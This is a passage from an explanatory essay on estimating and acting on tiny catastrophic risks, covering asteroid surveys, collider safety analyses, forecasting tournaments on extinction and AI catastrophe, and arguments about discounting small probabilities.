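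By 2025 astronomers had found more than 95 per cent of the near-Earth objects over a kilometre across, but a little under half of the estimated 25,000 over 140 metres. Two new telescopes should find many of the rest. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025, and about ten hours of observations revealed more than 2,000 unknown asteroids, including seven near-Earth objects. NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope, will detect asteroids by their heat, including dark ones that reflect little sunlight. NASA committed in 2022 to launching it by June 2028, at a development cost of about $1.2 billion. Largely because of this mission, NASA's planetary defence budget grew from about $4 million in 2009 to roughly $250 million a year in the mid-2020s.

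### What the search bought

The surveys have found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Their main result is a lower estimate of the risk. If objects over a kilometre across hit once in 500,000 years on average, the chance of an impact in any century is about 1 in 5,000. Once astronomers have catalogued 95 per cent of these objects and shown that none of those will hit, the chance for the coming century falls to about 1 in 100,000.

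The surveys could save lives only in the unlikely case that they found an asteroid on a collision course and someone deflected it. The official studies assume that a threat found early can be averted, so they count the whole reduction in risk as a benefit, but they include only the cost of the search. Adding the price of a deflection mission would change little, since governments would almost never need one. But if a mission had only a 50% chance of success, the benefit of the catalogue would fall by roughly half.

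The lower estimate has some practical value in itself, because a government that knows nearly all the large objects will miss has less reason to keep a deflection system ready or to store food in case of an impact.

### What remains undetected

About half a million near-Earth objects are larger than roughly 50 metres, the size at which they start to cause serious damage, and astronomers have found only a small fraction of them. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 was about 20 metres across, and the blast injured more than 1,000 people, mostly through broken glass. Telescopes on the ground could not see it coming because it approached from the direction of the Sun.

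De Wit and colleagues expect the new surveys to discover many objects only tens of metres across that fade before other telescopes can track them. Astronomers would then have more objects with a small but unresolved chance of impact than the large telescopes could follow. Farnocchia estimates that an object the size of 2024 YR4 hits Earth about once in 5,000 years. If 99 in 100 alerts issued at a 1 per cent chance of impact are for objects that miss, such alerts should occur about once in 50 years, provided that telescopes find every object that passes. A lower threshold for warnings would produce many more.

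Long-period comets, which spend most of their time far from the Sun, are the other gap. Astronomers would probably discover one only months before it hit. Both NASA teams put comets at about 1 per cent of the total risk, far less than Barrett's model allows for dark comets. But the 2003 team thought that among objects over 5 kilometres across, which could cause mass extinctions, comets might hit nearly as often as asteroids. An asteroid survey therefore does less to rule out human extinction than to rule out smaller disasters.

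### Why the case is unusually favourable

Craters provide a record of how often impacts happen, which many other feared catastrophes lack. Astronomers can also count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many they have missed. If 90 of every 100 asteroids that a survey sees are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 90 per cent complete. The NASA team describes this method along with others that correct for objects that are hard to see. Astronomers can therefore come close to measuring what share of asteroids the search finds, even though it has never found a large one on a collision course.

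There is also a way to deflect a dangerous asteroid. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened its orbit of just under 12 hours by about 33 minutes. NASA would have counted any change over 73 seconds as a success. This was one test on one asteroid, and a much larger asteroid would need a far stronger push.

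Deflection also depends on early warning. If an asteroid speeds up by 2 centimetres a second, after ten years it will be about 6,300 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been, roughly the radius of the Earth. After a month, the difference will be only about 50 kilometres. These figures ignore the way orbits magnify small changes.

Searching for asteroids does almost no harm, because telescopes do not affect them and the first response to an alarm is cheap. When 2024 YR4 passed the 1 per cent threshold, astronomers pointed more telescopes at it, and within a month they had all but ruled out an impact with the Earth, without anyone paying for a deflection mission. Deflection is riskier, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994, because a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. They thought misuse might be a greater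 danger than the asteroids, which is a reason to survey the sky thoroughly before building a permanent deflection system.

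## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Most of the catastrophes people fear have left no record comparable to impact craters, so researchers have to estimate their chances from smaller disasters, from long periods in which nothing went wrong, from models of how a disaster would unfold, or from the judgement of forecasters. Errors in these estimates can easily be large enough to change a decision. The threat in the health ministry's case has an expected toll far above the 500 lives the clinics save if its probability is one in a million, but an expected toll of only 8 if its probability is one in a billion.

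### Records of smaller events

Large disasters are rarer than small ones, and how quickly frequency falls with size among small disasters may suggest how often a very large one would happen. Suppose that disasters of some kind kill at least 1,000 people once a decade, and that disasters ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. A disaster that kills at least a billion people would then happen about once in 10 million years. If disasters ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, one that large would happen about once in 156,000 years. Nearly all the records are of small disasters, so they may not show which pattern holds for the largest ones.

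The pattern seen in small disasters also may not hold for large ones. A flood cannot kill people on another continent, however many small floods there have been, and a new technology could cause a large disaster through a mechanism that has never caused a small one.

Smaller disasters can still help check an estimate of an unprecedented one. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recommend that when a risk estimate also predicts how often smaller disasters happen, it should be compared with the record of those disasters. Harford (2026) makes a similar point about AI in *The problem with P(doom)*. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by waiting for the result, but people can observe smaller losses of life or money.

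In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such events prove much more common than this forecast implies, the experts will have a reason to raise their estimates of larger disasters, though only an indirect one, because a software error that kills 50 people by causing a power cut is weak evidence of whether AI could kill billions.

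### A clean run of trials

According to the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its chance in each trial is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For a chemical plant that has run a risky process 1,000 times without an explosion, this upper limit is about 0.3 per cent per run, if the runs are independent.

To derive the rule, let p be the chance of the event in each trial. The chance of n trials in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would be only 5 per cent likely:

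(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

For the plant, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent per run. If the true chance were higher, fewer than one plant in 20 would have such a clean record. The record also fits a true chance of zero, so the bound is not an estimate.

Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million trials without the event, and historical records rarely contain that many. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Counting each of those roughly 80 years as a trial gives a bound of just under 4 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear attack before 2100 would be over 90 per cent, so the record since 1945 is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk for the rest of the century. The rule also assumes that the trials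 are independent and alike, but arsenals, leaders and technology change from year to year.

### Why humanity's survival is weak evidence

Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. The rule of three would put the chance of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 100,000 a year. That limit may be too low, because we could only be here to observe a history in which humanity survived.

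If natural catastrophes destroyed 99 in 100 inhabited planets, everyone who checked would still find that their own planet had survived, just as they would if catastrophes destroyed only 1 in 100. People therefore can't tell from their own planet's survival which rate is correct. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in 2005, and Ord and colleagues describe it as a gap in an earlier safety case for a particle collider.

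Philosophers disagree about how much evidence our survival provides that catastrophes are unlikely. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Some people would similarly say that being alive is evidence that we live in a safer universe, since more of its inhabitants survive.

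Evidence from other bodies in space avoids most of this dispute. Nobody lives on the Moon, so people on Earth could have seen something destroy it. Its survival for 4.5 billion years is therefore ordinary evidence against any process that would have destroyed it, and so is the survival of the stars astronomers can see.

The chance of a catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light is harder to estimate, because nobody would see it coming or live to report it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate it. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. People could have found that the Earth was one of these planets, but it formed fairly late, which suggests that the catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year. This figure depends on their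 reasoning about observers and on a complex model of when planets formed.

### Models of how a disaster would happen

A causal model divides a disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. Engineers use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for systems such as nuclear reactors. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply it to AI because they think current assessments often test selectively and make little serious attempt to cover the ways a system could cause harm.

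A model's weakness is usually something it leaves out. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a power cut that disables all three, the true chance is about 100 times higher.

Some models provide reasons to think that a disaster is physically impossible, but no probability. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos analysed whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no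 basis for this number in the analysis. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, who suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

### The particle colliders

Particle colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Around 2000, people began to worry that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York might destroy the Earth. Similar worries later arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

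One fear was vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough disturbance could create a bubble of lower-energy space that expands at the speed of light, leaving nothing alive. Another fear was that the collider could produce a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would turn every atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it consumed the planet. Critics of the LHC mostly feared that it would create a small black hole that would grow inside the Earth.

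The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, high-energy particles that travel through space. They have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could start a catastrophe, one should have happened already. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983 to address the danger of vacuum decay.

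When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, however, the debris moves fast and may be less likely to react with the matter around it than debris from a collider, which can be almost at rest because the beams meet head-on. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. The group used the observed number of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth quickly during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon and got upper bounds from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions.

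Kent objected that these bounds were not small for an event that would kill everyone. With about 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million means

6,000,000,000 × 2/100,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

In a population of 6 billion, the bound of 1 in 100,000 allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved the RHIC collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues also wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but over that period their bound allows a high chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism.

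The Moon bounds are also weaker than they look. Busza and colleagues' figures correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that large. For 95 per cent confidence, the average must be three, as in the rule of three, which makes each bound three times as high.

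Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection had some merit, since nobody expected 120 deaths. Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero and that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against strangelets convincing. He argued only that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient proof of safety should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound. Few people would have accepted a risk that high in this case.

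Kent also asked what level of risk existing policy would allow. British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. The equivalent limit for killing everyone on Earth is about 1 in 1,000 trillion per year. Some people at the laboratories preferred an "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not usually justify imposing an avoidable one, and that people may be able to avoid asteroids too.

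The 2008 safety analysis for black holes at the LHC, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, relied on a sequence of arguments. Established physics implies that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If one argument is mistaken, the safety case can therefore still rely on the others.

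Both colliders went on to run for years without disaster. This is only weak further evidence that they were safe, because nobody would have survived a disaster to report it.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

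X is the disaster, and A means that the safety argument is sound. The number in the report is P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. P(X | not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

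P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. For a more likely disaster, such as one the report put at 10 per cent, that possibility would barely change the estimate.

Doubt about the argument behind a very low estimate should usually raise the estimate. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, almost any other plausible value is higher. When an estimate is near the middle of the scale, doubt should lower it as often as it raises it.

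Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. They also accept that their own paper could be wrong. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the example would rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

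### Setting the two numbers

The chance that an argument is flawed, P(not A), is the easier number to estimate. Ord and colleagues start with the rate at which journals retract papers. Journals in a large medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious errors is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. But a safety report for a major experiment may get more checking than an ordinary paper, and not every error affects the conclusion.

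The authors also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The argument is sound only if all of them hold up, and past failures give a rough idea of how often each goes wrong:

- In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.
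- In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy when its designers had predicted between 4 and 8. They understood the theory, but their model ignored reactions in one of the materials.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. The analysis by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the analysis would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one, which is far larger than the risk it reported.

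P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is much harder to estimate. The reader is then roughly back to what she would have believed without the argument. For strangelets, she could list what else would have to be true for a disaster: stable strange matter exists, it can have a negative charge, the collider can make it, it survives long enough to meet ordinary matter, and a runaway reaction follows. If she gave each condition a one-in-ten chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100,000. These numbers are only an illustration, but physicists can debate each one separately.

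The answer depends heavily on this judgement. If P(X | not A) in the earlier example were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall chance of disaster would be about 2 in a billion, not one in a million. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable, which they consider too bold to assume without a substantive argument. The formula shows that a report's figure of one in a billion is not enough, but it doesn't give the number that should replace it.

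A second, independent argument can reduce the remaining risk. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the estimate in the example would fall from one in a million to about 2 in a billion. For a threat to 8 billion people, expected deaths would drop from about 8,000 to about 16. Paying scientists to construct and check such an argument is a form of search, and often a cheap one. But truly independent arguments are hard to find. Kent points out that the cosmic-ray bounds and the theoretical case against strangelets rely on some of the same physics.

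### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When records and models can't provide an estimate, people have to rely on judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some people, whom he calls superforecasters, are unusually good at predicting events up to a year or two ahead. Forecasting contests are much less suited to extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and that it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-term ones.

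The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to work around these problems in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Eighty superforecasters and 89 domain experts made forecasts, explained their reasons, argued with each other and revised their answers. Because FRI could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, it offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

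The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. As FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a catastrophe meant that at least 10 per cent of the world's population died within five years. The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*

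| Cause | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Any | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| AI | Domain experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The format may be partly responsible. Some participants later complained that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions, and 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

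The choice of experts probably affected the results too. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement already worry about extinction.

The wording of a question can matter even more. When FRI surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this effect, because they had considered the subject before or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold distortion would exceed the gap between 1 and 6 per cent.

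### Checking the forecasters

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall much faster than it did.

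Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer medians to any single expert's opinion. But people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly, so the results help little in choosing between 1 and 6 per cent.

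More results of this kind may not help much with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to each of a series of unrelated disasters. By the rule of three, about 3,000 of these forecasts would have to pass without a single disaster happening before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that the estimate was too high.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and in September 2026 it began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts with the models' and uses much the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament.

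| Median forecast | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

The panel's figures for 2100 are about half those of the experts in the 2022 tournament. FRI asked different people, so this does not show that experts have become less worried.

Much of the panel's uncertainty is about how fast AI will improve. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The panel may be underestimating the speed, which by its own estimates would mean a higher risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able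 to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model from the AI company Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less conventional ones. A good record on questions such as elections is therefore only indirect evidence that the models' extinction forecasts are accurate.

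Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI, but setting priorities without them is difficult. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) compares superforecasting with the approach of the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, who would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a threat to a whole system. The paper concedes that nobody knows how much forecasting methods can improve judgements about rare disasters, but questions how Taleb could justify so many false alarms without at least tacitly judging how likely the disasters are.

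## Whether some probabilities are small enough to ignore

The ministry would have far less estimating to do if it could ignore every threat below a certain probability. It might treat them as impossible, or accept that they are possible but leave them out of its decisions.

### The case against zero

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once an agent has learned some evidence E, shows why an agent can never revise a probability of zero. If P(H) = 0, then

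P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0.

Suppose one ministry gives the undiscovered pathogen a one in a million chance of existing and another gives it zero. Three independent laboratory results then arrive, each 100 times as likely if the pathogen exists as if it doesn't. The first ministry should now think the pathogen about as likely to exist as not, while the second will still be certain that it doesn't exist.

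The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone can settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have given even the theory that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of perhaps one in a million, so that astronauts returning with samples of it could change his mind.

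Some philosophers hold that a rational agent must give every possibility a probability above zero, a requirement called regularity. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) sets out a betting argument for it. Someone who gives a proposition zero probability should be willing to give away a bet that pays the recipient £1 if the proposition is true, even though the giver could lose £1 and cannot gain anything.

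Regularity is hard to maintain when there are infinitely many possibilities. If a perfectly sharp dart is thrown at a board, at most 10 points can each have a probability of 1/10 or more of being hit, at most 100 can each have a probability of 1/100 or more, and so on. All the points with a positive probability could therefore be put in a single numbered list, but a board has more points than any such list can hold. Nearly every point must then have a probability of zero, even though the dart is certain to hit some point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes, some events with probability zero do happen.

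One response is to give each point an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* objects that shifting or rotating a set of outcomes could then change its probability. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, argues that the proposal rests on mistakes. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, proves that for any such system of probabilities, a large enough collection of mutually exclusive possibilities will include at least one with probability zero.

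The philosopher Alan Hájek rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* He had already proved in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that every assignment of probabilities has infinitely many "trouble spots", where a genuine possibility gets a probability of zero, an infinitesimal or vague probability, or no probability at all.

These objections do little to help a ministry that wants to give a pathogen zero probability. They concern possibilities that no observation could tell apart, such as a dart hitting one exact point rather than its neighbour. Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, makes the related point that the difficulty of learning from an event with probability zero is no reason to avoid zero for events that an agent would never have to learn from. But a laboratory could find a pathogen, and the ministry would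 need to learn from that discovery. The ministry can also give every threat on a very long list a probability above zero. Even on an endless list, the probabilities can be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their total never exceeds 1.

### The case for a cut-off

Small-probability discounting, the rule that an agent ignores outcomes below some threshold when it decides, doesn't require the agent to believe that anything is impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the early eighteenth century to solve a puzzle about gambling, now known as the St. Petersburg paradox. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected winnings are

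(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …,

which grows without limit. Anyone who maximised expected winnings would pay any price to play, even though the player has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4. Bernoulli thought that very improbable cases should count for nothing. Each outcome that remains adds $1, so the value of the game depends on where the threshold lies.

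| Proposer | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon (1777) | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, which healthy men of that age disregard | $13 |
| Condorcet (1785) | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37, which keeps nobody awake | $17 |
| Borel (twentieth century) | 1 in 1 million, for everyday life | Roughly a Parisian's daily chance of dying in a traffic accident | $19 |
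| Monton (2019) | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A personal threshold, which may reasonably differ between people | $50 |

The choice of threshold changes the price of the game by a factor of four, but it can determine whether a catastrophe is counted at all. A 1 in 200,000 chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 40,000 deaths. Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds would remove it from the calculation, while Monton's would leave it in.

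One objection to Buffon's reason is that people may be wrong to ignore the risks they ignore. His example also has another explanation. A healthy man of 56 can do little today to avoid dying before tomorrow, so he has no reason to think about it, however much weight he gives the probability. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that refusing to ignore small probabilities is worse, because utility-maximisers who accept gambles like the St. Petersburg game will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

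Decision theory tells agents to ignore outcomes with probability zero. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that no practical rule can demand infinite precision, so agents may also ignore outcomes whose probabilities fall within some margin of zero. He sets no universal margin because it can differ from one decision to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this permits people to ignore small probabilities but does not require them to. Someone who paid a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game would still be rational by Smith's rule.

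Regulators use thresholds too. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes them as a widespread feature of US risk regulation. "De minimis" is a legal phrase for matters too small to deserve attention. US agencies often use a one in a million lifetime risk of cancer as a cut-off. For natural hazards, they may plan for a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, or an earthquake expected once in 475 years (about a 10 per cent chance in 50 years).

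Officials and risk analysts have offered several reasons for ignoring probabilities below some threshold. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) reviews the philosopher Martin Peterson's critique of these reasons. One proposal is to ignore a risk from human activity if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks are serious, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas, and some risks from human activity have no natural equivalent.

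Another proposal is to ignore harm that scientists could never detect. Sven Ove Hansson's example of three poisons shows the problem. Suppose each poison adds half a percentage point to the risk of death for 1,000 people, killing five of them. If almost nobody would otherwise have died, investigators can identify the five victims. If 10 people would have died anyway, investigators can tell that there were about five extra deaths but not who the victims were. If 100 people would have died anyway, investigators can't distinguish the five extra deaths from ordinary variation. Ignoring only the third poison seems hard to justify, since all three are equally deadly.

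Peterson favours a vague threshold and thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this depends on how many people face the risk. In a population of 100 billion billion, a risk of that size would kill 100 million. Some versions of the principle avoid this objection by applying the threshold to the expected loss instead of the probability. Under such a rule, the ministry could not ignore a one in a million chance of losing 8 billion lives.

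### Splitting a risk into slices

Whether a danger falls below a threshold can also depend on how many exposures to it the agent considers at once. If not looking makes a serious injury 100 times as likely, then, based on British accident figures, the chance of one when crossing a road without looking is very roughly 8 in a million. That is far below Buffon's threshold, so someone who applied the threshold to each crossing would never have a reason to look. But a person who crossed one road a day for 70 years without looking would have about an 18 per cent chance of serious injury.

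The problem is worse when many people face the risk. If a chemical gives each of about 340 million Americans a one in a million chance of dying, it will kill about 340 of them. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a regulator that can apply the threshold to small groups or to everyone. If the regulator considers one small group at a time, it may ignore the risk in every group, even though someone will almost certainly die. If it considers the whole population, it must predict who will be exposed over time and which other chemicals people will introduce. The threshold then saves little effort, although saving effort was one of the main reasons for having it.

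*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems could try, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. If 100,000 systems tried and each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be above 99 per cent. But an operator who used Buffon's threshold would ignore the chance that their own system would work. If every operator reasoned this way, nobody would try and the asteroid would almost certainly hit.

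Defenders of a threshold can reply that it should apply to policies, not single acts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this view to seatbelts. The chance that a seatbelt saves a driver's life on one trip is tiny, but drivers can treat wearing one as a lifelong commitment, and the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. Similarly, Nicholas Smith's flexible margin doesn't require anyone to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million risks. Kosonen considers a version in which each asteroid-defence operator asks whether the whole group has a real chance of success.

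These replies handle the examples well, but they need a rule for deciding which acts belong together. The ministry's search could count as a single project with a tiny chance of success or as one part of the world's efforts to prevent extinction. A threshold does not determine which description to use. Kosonen's version also makes an operator's duty depend on how many other systems exist, even if they are far away and have no effect on whether the operator's own system works.

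*On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (Aven and Seif, 2022) defends thresholds as useful for handling risk in practice. A regulator might, for example, use them only where the evidence behind a probability is strong. Lundgren and Stefánsson think the choice between applying a threshold to small groups and applying it to the whole population would cause the same difficulty however strong the evidence is.

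### How the agent describes the outcomes

Describing an outcome in more detail can also push its probability below the threshold. A well-shuffled pack of 52 cards can end up in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, so the chance of any particular order is far below even Monton's threshold. An agent that ignored every order would have nothing left to consider, although one of them is certain to occur. Similarly, "a pathogen kills everyone" may have a probability of one in a million, but "a pathogen that first appears in Lagos on a Tuesday in March kills everyone" is much less likely.

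Kosonen discusses a repair that treats outcomes as the same if they have the same utility. All orders of the cards then count as one outcome, unless something depends on the order, and so do all the ways the pathogen could kill everyone. But the repair fails when there are many different payoffs. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the top prize is $20,000, each of the 20,002 equally likely results has a probability below Buffon's threshold. A player can lose at most $1 and wins almost $10,000 on average, so the game is clearly worth playing. But an agent that ignored every result with a probability below the threshold would again have nothing to consider.

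Tail discounting solves this problem. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, up to the threshold probability. In Pruss's game, the agent would ignore a few of the lowest and highest payoffs and keep the thousands in between.

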